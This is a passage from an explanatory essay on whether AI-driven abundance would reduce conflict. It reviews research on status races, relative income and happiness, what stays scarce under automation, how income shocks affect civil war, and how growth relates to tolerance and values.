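Frank thinks such races can spread down from the rich. When top earners build bigger houses, people slightly less rich start to find their own houses small and build bigger ones too, and so on down the income scale. He calls this an expenditure cascade. The median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's real income hardly changed. Parents who don't care about the size of their house may still have to join in, because better schools tend to be where houses cost more. The figures fit his account,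 but easier mortgages could also have led people to buy bigger houses.

### What people choose when asked

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. A third chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. When all the incomes were four times larger, 48% chose the first world.

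A simple formula helps to interpret these answers. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

ln(own income) + r × ln(own income / others' income),

where r is the weight they give to relative position. Moving from the first world to the second adds ln 2 through the first term and takes away 2r × ln 2 through the second. The person therefore prefers the first world if r is more than one half. Multiplying every income by four makes no difference to this threshold. If the extra people who chose the first world at the higher incomes meant what they said, they would give relative position more weight when they were richer. That is what Keynes would have expected.

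People care more about rank in some things than in others. In Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 survey, they cared most about it for attractiveness and praise from a boss, and least for holiday time. *Mea Culpa*, a round-up of later surveys, reports that Swedes cared a lot about relative income and cars but not about relative leisure or car safety. Another survey in the round-up found that people cared considerably about rank even in holidays and insurance, though less than in houses and cars. If machines give people more free time, most should be able to enjoy it without minding that their neighbours have it too.

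Nobody's income depends on how they answer these survey questions. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers change with the survey's structure and with what respondents know, and that people's actual decisions show that they care more about real income than relative income. Some respondents may also suspect that prices would be higher in a world where everyone else earns $200,000, even if the survey rules this out.

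### What happens when people learn what others earn

Frank claims that relative income predicts happiness far better than absolute income. His evidence includes Japan, where average happiness hardly changed while incomes rose many times over. But in the larger polls in the previous section, people in richer countries were more satisfied, so absolute income surely matters too.

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, compared the happiness of about 10,000 Americans with average earnings in their local areas of around 150,000 people each. In his simplest calculation, doubling a household's income was associated with a rise in happiness of about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and doubling average local earnings was associated with a fall of the same size. On those figures, doubling everyone's income would make nobody happier. When Luttmer used a better measure of household income,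 people's own income seemed to matter more than their neighbours', but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect was stronger for people who socialised with their neighbours, and it came mostly from neighbours with the same level of education. This suggests that people were comparing themselves with others, rather than suffering from something else about rich areas, such as higher prices. But when Luttmer followed the same people over time, the evidence was weaker, and for those who hadn't moved house it was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

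A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of California's state employees online, including those of University of California staff. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses about the website, then surveyed all the employees a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19% to nearly half, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

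Card and colleagues analysed 6,411 replies. Among people paid less than the median for their kind of job in their department, the email lowered satisfaction with work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The effect on those who actually looked up salaries was probably larger. People paid above the median became no more satisfied, and rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

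If employees had treated their colleagues' salaries mainly as a sign of what they might earn later, the low-paid should have been pleased. One weakness is that only about a fifth of employees answered the survey. But a similar email about a website without colleagues' salaries reduced the response rate about as much as the email about the salary website did, so information about salaries probably did not determine who replied.

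Norway's tax records had long been public, but from 2001 anyone could search them easily online, which created a larger, unplanned version of this experiment. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that online access widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

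People may rate their happiness by comparison with others, so someone with rich neighbours could give a lower score without feeling any worse. Luttmer partly checked for this using more concrete questions, such as how often people worried about money. But people can be dissatisfied without wanting to take something from a colleague. None of these studies measured whether people would fight over rank, and none included anyone living in the kind of wealth that Drexler describes.

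### What stays scarce when machines do the work

If machines could make nearly everything, people who wanted to stand out would need something that machines couldn't supply to everyone. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects much of this to be human work. He describes a growing "relational sector" of jobs such as teaching, nursing, therapy and craftwork, in which customers value the person as well as the result.

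Part of Imas's evidence comes from experiments on exclusion with Kristóf Madarász. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off to anyone. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued human-made art 44% more when the print was the only copy than when it was one of many, but AI-generated art only 21% more. Imas thinks the increase was smaller for AI-generated art because people assume that an AI could always make another.

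Imas considers this good news for workers, but it is less good for anyone who hopes abundance will bring peace. Suppose ten people would each pay $5 for a mug if everyone could have one, and $10 if half of them had to go without. A seller would earn $50 from selling either ten mugs or five. Even if mugs cost almost nothing to make, the seller would have no reason to make more than five.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell first shows how strong Imas's case could be. He imagines people who get up to 10 points of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 point from human-made ones:

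u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K and L are the amounts of machine-made and human-made goods per person. The table keeps L at 1 and assumes that the price of each good is proportional to what one more unit would add to satisfaction.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Even if people had only a mild taste for work done by humans, they would eventually spend almost all their money on it, because they would have as much as they could use of everything else.

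Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people bought cars and smartphones instead. Watching human performances also takes time that people could spend on other things.

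Trammell and Imas argued about this in the comments on Imas's essay. Trammell pointed out that the rich have always spent more than the poor on handmade things, but that people today spend almost nothing on live performers despite being hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages. Imas replied that performers are too narrow a test, since the wider relational sector employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. He added that rich people today still pay for human work even though they could buy cheap machine-made versions, which rich people in the Middle Ages couldn't do. Trammell answered that they may do so only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would prefer. Today's spending can't settle the disagreement, because it is about goods that don't exist yet.

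Another argument for human work relies on status alone. If everyone had a machine that made any object for free, no object could show that its owner was special. Other people's time would still be scarce, since each person has only 24 hours a day. People who wanted to show their rank would therefore pay for human service, much as some now pay extra for handmade furniture.

This kind of status is scarce however rich people become. If it takes a full-time household staff of 20 to impress the neighbours, at most one person in 21 can have one. The staff might also be hard to keep, because people who already had everything else for free would want something in return that machines couldn't give them, perhaps the employer's own time or land.

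Trammell expects the rich to compete in other ways as well. They already buy sports teams and newspapers partly for prestige, and some simply want to own more than anyone else. He argues that wealth will increasingly pass to those who compete by investing, because their money grows while others spend theirs on servants. A contest over wealth would be much worse for everyone else than one over servants, because two people who each wanted the larger fortune could use any amount of energy and land to get ahead.

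Trammell also lists "contest goods", such as weapons, lawyers, advertising and defences against hackers, whose value depends on having more of them than an opponent. Machines could make far more of these without making anyone more likely to win. In some contests, spending would level off. Once both sides in a lawsuit have excellent lawyers, extra lawyers may add little, and the strength of the case decides the result. In a war, though, the side that spends most might be almost certain to win, so neither side could safely stop spending.

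### Do people want scarcity?

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, accepts that AI may well make material goods plentiful, but expects just as much conflict afterwards because "humans want scarcity, and they want conflict." He thinks the resources that people consider important will change. He adds that people now treat internet access and washing machines, which their ancestors could not have had, as basic necessities.

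The evidence supports part of this. People valued the product in Imas's study more when others couldn't have it, and many of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents said they would give up income to stay ahead of others. New status goods do replace old ones. If tailored suits became cheap, for example, job candidates would need another way to stand out.

But neither candidate wants a conflict, and both would be glad if neither had bought an expensive suit. At the University of California, learning about colleagues' pay upset people in the lower half and did nothing for those in the upper half. If people generally enjoyed being ahead, one would expect the upper half to have been pleased. Most people who chose between the two worlds also preferred the higher income, even at the higher incomes. Some people surely do enjoy beating others, and a few of them with enough power could cause a lot of trouble.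 That is a good reason to doubt that abundance alone would end conflict, but it doesn't show that there would be as much conflict as before.

### More ladders, and nearer neighbours

The simplest reply to the scarcity of status is to create more rankings. Splitting a club of a thousand people into a hundred clubs of ten produces a hundred champions instead of one. A man with an ordinary income can be the best baker in his village without taking anything from a rich neighbour. This works without a formal agreement, but people have to care about different things. Baking contests won't help the baker much if he would give up all his prizes to be as rich as the neighbour, and more rankings won't help two governments that both want to lead the world.

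People can also compare themselves with a smaller group. Suppose two people earn $50,000 and two earn $150,000, and each compares their income with their group's average. In one mixed group, the average is $100,000, so the poorer two earn half the average and the richer two earn one and a half times the average. If they split into a poorer pair and a richer pair, everyone earns the average of their pair. Luttmer notes that when satisfaction rises linearly with relative position, such sorting makes people more equal but no happier on average. But if being behind hurts and being ahead brings no pleasure, as in California, separating them would help the poorer pair without hurting the richer pair.

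Separating rich and poor people into different neighbourhoods would have other drawbacks, since it usually separates their schools too. Hiding information has fewer drawbacks, but pay secrecy makes it easier to underpay people. Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to find out who has looked up their tax records. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might discourage snooping while still allowing searches for good reasons. Billionaires who hardly compare themselves with ordinary people could keep Drexler's starships without upsetting many neighbours, although other billionaires would still notice the starships.

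### Taxes, games and giving up the wish

Frank proposes discouraging wasteful races with a tax, similar to a charge on pollution. In the interview example, a tax of more than $1,200 on tailored suits would stop both candidates from buying them. Neither would pay the tax, and each would be $1,800 better off. The tax would need to rise with wealth. If the job were worth ten times as much and the suits cost the same, the tax would have to exceed $28,200.

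Rivals may refuse such a tax. If Ben could afford a tailored suit and Ana couldn't, he would expect $6,000 without the tax and $4,800 with it, so he would vote against it. A government can overrule Ben, but nobody can tax two great powers that are racing to build the larger fleet unless both agree. A tax on spending would also miss people who compete by owning more, because it doesn't apply to savings. A wealth tax would reach them but, like Trammell and Patel's tax on capital, would need countries to cooperate.

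Rivals for status could also compete in a harmless contest. Two rich men who want to know which of them is better could race identical yachts, which would limit the advantage of a larger fortune. A contest doesn't have to be useful to carry prestige, since people still pay to watch human chess players although computers play far better. But the loser has to accept the result, and a government that loses at football still has its army and may decide that the football didn't matter.

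People could also try to stop caring about rank. A person can do this without a rival's agreement, and future technology might make it easier. It works best when rank brings only the pleasure of being ahead. If Ana stops caring how she looks and wears a plain suit while Ben wears a tailored one, she may feel better, but her expected gain falls from $3,000 to $1,800. Similarly, a country that no longer wanted to be the strongest might not mind coming second, but it would still need some way to defend itself against a rival that still wanted the top spot.

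## Has wealth made people with different values fight less?

A country would need fewer defences if wealth made its rivals less inclined to fight. Civil wars are rare in rich countries, and their link to low income is one of the most consistent findings in research on them. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin think this is largely because rich governments have stronger armies and better roads, which make it easier to put down a rebellion. If they are right, rich countries could be peaceful even if wealth has not made their people more willing to live with those they disagree with.

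The pattern also doesn't show whether peace comes from being rich or from growing richer. Once growth has ended, people can only be rich.

### When the rains fail

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) studied how sudden changes in income affected civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It counted a civil conflict in any year when fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people. By that definition, the countries were in conflict 27% of the time.

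War damages economies, so a bad economic year might result from fighting rather than cause it. The researchers therefore used only the part of growth that rainfall could predict. Few African farmers irrigate their fields, so a dry year makes people poorer. War cannot cause a drought, so any link between the two must run from drought to war. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 points, or nearly half. With its margin of error, that estimate ranges from about 2 to 24 points.

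Neither a country's initial wealth nor its religious and ethnic diversity made a reliable difference to its risk of conflict. A sudden loss of income raised that risk about as much in the richer African countries as in the poorer ones. In this group of mostly poor countries, such a loss predicted conflict better than poverty or religious differences did.

The economist Antonio Ciccone challenged the method, arguing that rainfall tends to return to normal, so a fall from one year to the next may only mean that the first year was unusually wet. Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the finding holds when they use the amount of rain instead of the change. However, they had reported in their original paper that such results were not always statistically significant.

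A more basic problem is that rain may affect violence other than through income, for example by making roads impassable. In Indian districts downstream of dams, incomes depend much less on rain, yet rainfall still predicts riots there. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential problems of this kind for research that relies on the weather. According to NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, the link between rain, income and conflict is also weaker outside Africa, because fewer people there depend on rain-fed farms. The link is therefore weak evidence about rich countries.

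### Coffee and oil in Colombia

World prices offer a better test because a Colombian municipality has almost no effect on the world price of oil. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared more than 950 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during the war between the government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries.

The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths, relative to places that grew no coffee. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14% in oil-producing municipalities.

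Violence therefore rose both in regions that lost income and in regions that gained it. Coffee takes a lot of labour, so the fall in its price cut wages and working hours, and people gave up less by joining an armed group. Dube and Vargas call this the opportunity cost effect. Oil employs few people, and the rise in its price mostly gave local governments more money for armed groups to steal, which Dube and Vargas call the rapacity effect. Kidnappings of politicians and community leaders also increased in oil regions. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

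Satellite images showed no extra coca in the coffee regions, which is evidence against another explanation, that ruined coffee farmers switched to coca and brought in the drug trade.

The pattern holds beyond Colombia. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, found 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and could combine the results of 37. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people dig by hand, such as river diamonds, increased it. These effects cancelled out, so on average higher commodity prices had no effect on conflict.

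The effects look small in standardised units. A rise of one standard deviation in farm prices lowered conflict by 0.021 standard deviations, and the same rise in oil prices increased it by 0.010. But coffee prices rose by 190% between 1993 and 1998, which by this estimate cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. The farm estimate is also less certain than the oil one. It falls by more than half when the method allows the true effect to differ between studies, and chance could explain the smaller estimate.

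*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) found that in 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices made the outbreak of full-scale civil war, with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, about 30% less likely. These wars had seemed to be an exception because an earlier study found that farm prices had little effect on whether they began. Ciccone, who used fixed crop weights, traced that result to the earlier study's price index, which weighted each crop by its recent share of a country's exports and so could change when farmers abandoned a crop because they saw war coming.

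### Is AI wealth more like coffee or oil?

In an early draft of their paper, Dube and Vargas (2008) explained the Colombian results with a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people choose between working and stealing. A small version of the model shows how growth affects that choice.

Suppose each of 100 people can work for a wage w or join an armed group, while machines and land earn C in total. If x people join, they take a fraction x / (x + 150) of all income and share it equally. Each raider then gets (C + w(100 − x)) / (x + 150), and each worker keeps 150w / (x + 150). People keep joining until these are equal, which happens when

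x = C / w − 50.

If the formula gives a negative number, nobody joins.

| Income of machines and land | Wage | Raiders out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 120 | 1 | 70 |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The second row is like a rise in the price of coffee, and the third is like a rise in the price of oil. In the last row everyone is a thousand times richer, but the armed group is the same size as before because the wage and the prize have grown in proportion.

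If machines do most of the work, wealth from AI will be much more like wealth from oil. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to owners after full automation, so the wealth people could win by fighting would be enormous compared with any wage. On this model, the transition could give ordinary people more reason to fight, although Drexler hopes it will make powers share.

A dividend could change this, depending on who receives it. Suppose that, in the third row, the government takes 36 of the 120 that machines and land earn and pays 0.4 to each person who hasn't joined the armed group. The number of raiders then falls from 70 to 10. If raiders received the payment too, 70 people would still join, because they would keep the payment either way. The dividend would therefore keep the peace only if the government could withhold it from raiders, and the government could use the same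 power against the bull festival.

How easily people can seize the wealth also matters. Ciccone cites evidence from 132 countries that higher oil prices increase conflict where the oil is mostly onshore and reduce it where the oil is mostly offshore. A data centre would be harder to loot than a diamond field because rebels would still need electricity, spare chips and engineers to run it. But whoever captured the government could tax every data centre in the country. The government might also have machines guarding it, and then the number of people willing to fight would matter much less.

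In the model, each extra unit of money is worth the same however much a person already has, so the model leaves out people who would have nearly everything they want with a dividend. The African and Colombian studies can't show whether such people would still fight, because almost nobody studied was anywhere near that rich.

### Growing up in good times

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that societies become more tolerant, generous and democratic when most people's living standards are rising. People judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. He thinks that when they are clearly better off than they used to be, they worry less about how they compare with their neighbours, and so have less reason to resist the progress of other groups.

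Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. In the United States, for instance, the civil rights movement won its great victories during the rapid growth after the Second World War, while segregation grew harsher during the hard times of the late nineteenth century. He admits that the Great Depression doesn't fit, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal. There are few such episodes, and each has many possible causes.

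A survey gives some support to the psychology. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains generally come at the expense of others. The questions covered ethnic groups, income classes, citizens and non-citizens, and countries that trade. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most zero-sum.

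Respondents also rated the income of their own household, and of their parents', grandparents' and great-grandparents' households, on a five-step scale relative to other families at the time. Each step a person had risen above their parents was associated with a score about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people with the same relative income today, the difference was about twice as large, so a family's past income seemed to matter as well as its current income.

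But growth can't increase this kind of mobility, because the scale measures income relative to other families. It might help that people who had moved down the scale were not clearly more zero-sum in their thinking than people who had stayed in place.

A second analysis by Chinoy and colleagues is therefore more informative about growth. Using World Values Survey answers from 91,029 people across many countries, they compared zero-sum thinking with how fast each person's country had grown during their first 20 years. A country that grows 3% a year for 20 years becomes about 80% richer. Growing up with that growth rather than none was associated with a zero-sum score only about 0.011 lower on the same 0-to-1 scale.

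Friedman's theory implies that a rich society could become less tolerant when it stopped growing. In the American survey, younger people saw the world as more zero-sum than older people did, although they had grown up in a richer country. During their childhoods, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans had grown much more slowly than when older people were children. By the international estimate, however, a fall in growth from 2% a year to zero would raise the zero-sum score by less than 0.01. That is reassuring, but the estimate comes from comparing faster-growing countries with slower-growing ones, so it isn't a guide to what would happen if growth stopped everywhere at once.

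People would also have better reason to think this way by then, if they were dividing a fixed number of galaxies.

Zero-sum thinking is also different from hostility. Americans who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support restrictions on immigration, but also universal health care and affirmative action. Less zero-sum thinking would please the left on some issues and the right on others, and might not make either side like the other more.

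### Rich democracies that dislike themselves

Pollsters measure political hostility by asking voters to rate how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 to 100. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared these ratings in 12 rich democracies over about four decades. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party about 27 points above the other. By 2020 the gap was about 56 points, although output per person had nearly doubled. Hostility rose by less in five of the other countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden.

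All 12 countries became richer over the period, so wealth did not determine whether hostility rose or fell. Friedman could reply that most Americans gained little from their country's growth. A comparison of 20 Western democracies by the political scientists Noam Gidron, James Adams and Will Horne partly supports him. They found more hostility where unemployment and inequality were high, but also where politicians clashed over immigration and national identity. A mature civilization could share its wealth fairly and still have cultural disputes like these.

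None of these countries had a civil war during the period. This fits Fearon and Laitin's view that a strong state can keep the peace among people who dislike each other.

### Values that moved apart

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected wealth to change what people value. He argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce while they are growing up and mostly keep those priorities for life. People raised in hunger or war would therefore care most about order and stable prices, and people raised in safety would care more about free speech and having a say. In surveys of six West European countries around 1970, among people over 65, those who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and having a say first by more than ten to one. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal.

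On this theory, growth would only have to last until a society was rich enough for children to grow up secure. Later generations would keep the new values without further growth. These values could also remove some disputes that money can't settle. For example, Prude would no longer object to Lewd reading the book if he came to think that what other people read was their own business.

Values have not changed at the same pace everywhere. Between 1981 and 2022, about 406,000 people in 76 countries answered the same 40 questions in the World Values Survey. National averages moved apart on 27 of them. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its most recent one, while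 the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

The main divide in values is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found a similar divide growing within Europe between 1990 and 2014, along a line that no longer follows the Iron Curtain. Worldwide, the divergence slowed, with no significant increase between the 2000s and the 2010s. People within the same country did not generally grow further apart.

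Hong Kong and Canada show why wealth alone can't explain the divide. Both produced about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. Both moved in the direction Inglehart predicted, but the gap between them grew by half.

Hong Kong may be on the same path as Canada but further behind, in which case the gap should eventually close. Or religion and history may lead rich societies to different values, as the philosophical case against convergence would suggest. Forty years of surveys can't show which is right, and they record what people think now rather than what they would think after long reflection.

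More tolerant values would not end every dispute over how other people live, even if they spread everywhere. Inglehart thought that people who grew up secure were more likely to join environmental and peace movements, because they had less need to worry about their own survival. The campaigners against the bull festival may be such people. Wealth could make them more tolerant of their neighbours' marriages and religion while also giving them more reason to care about the bull.
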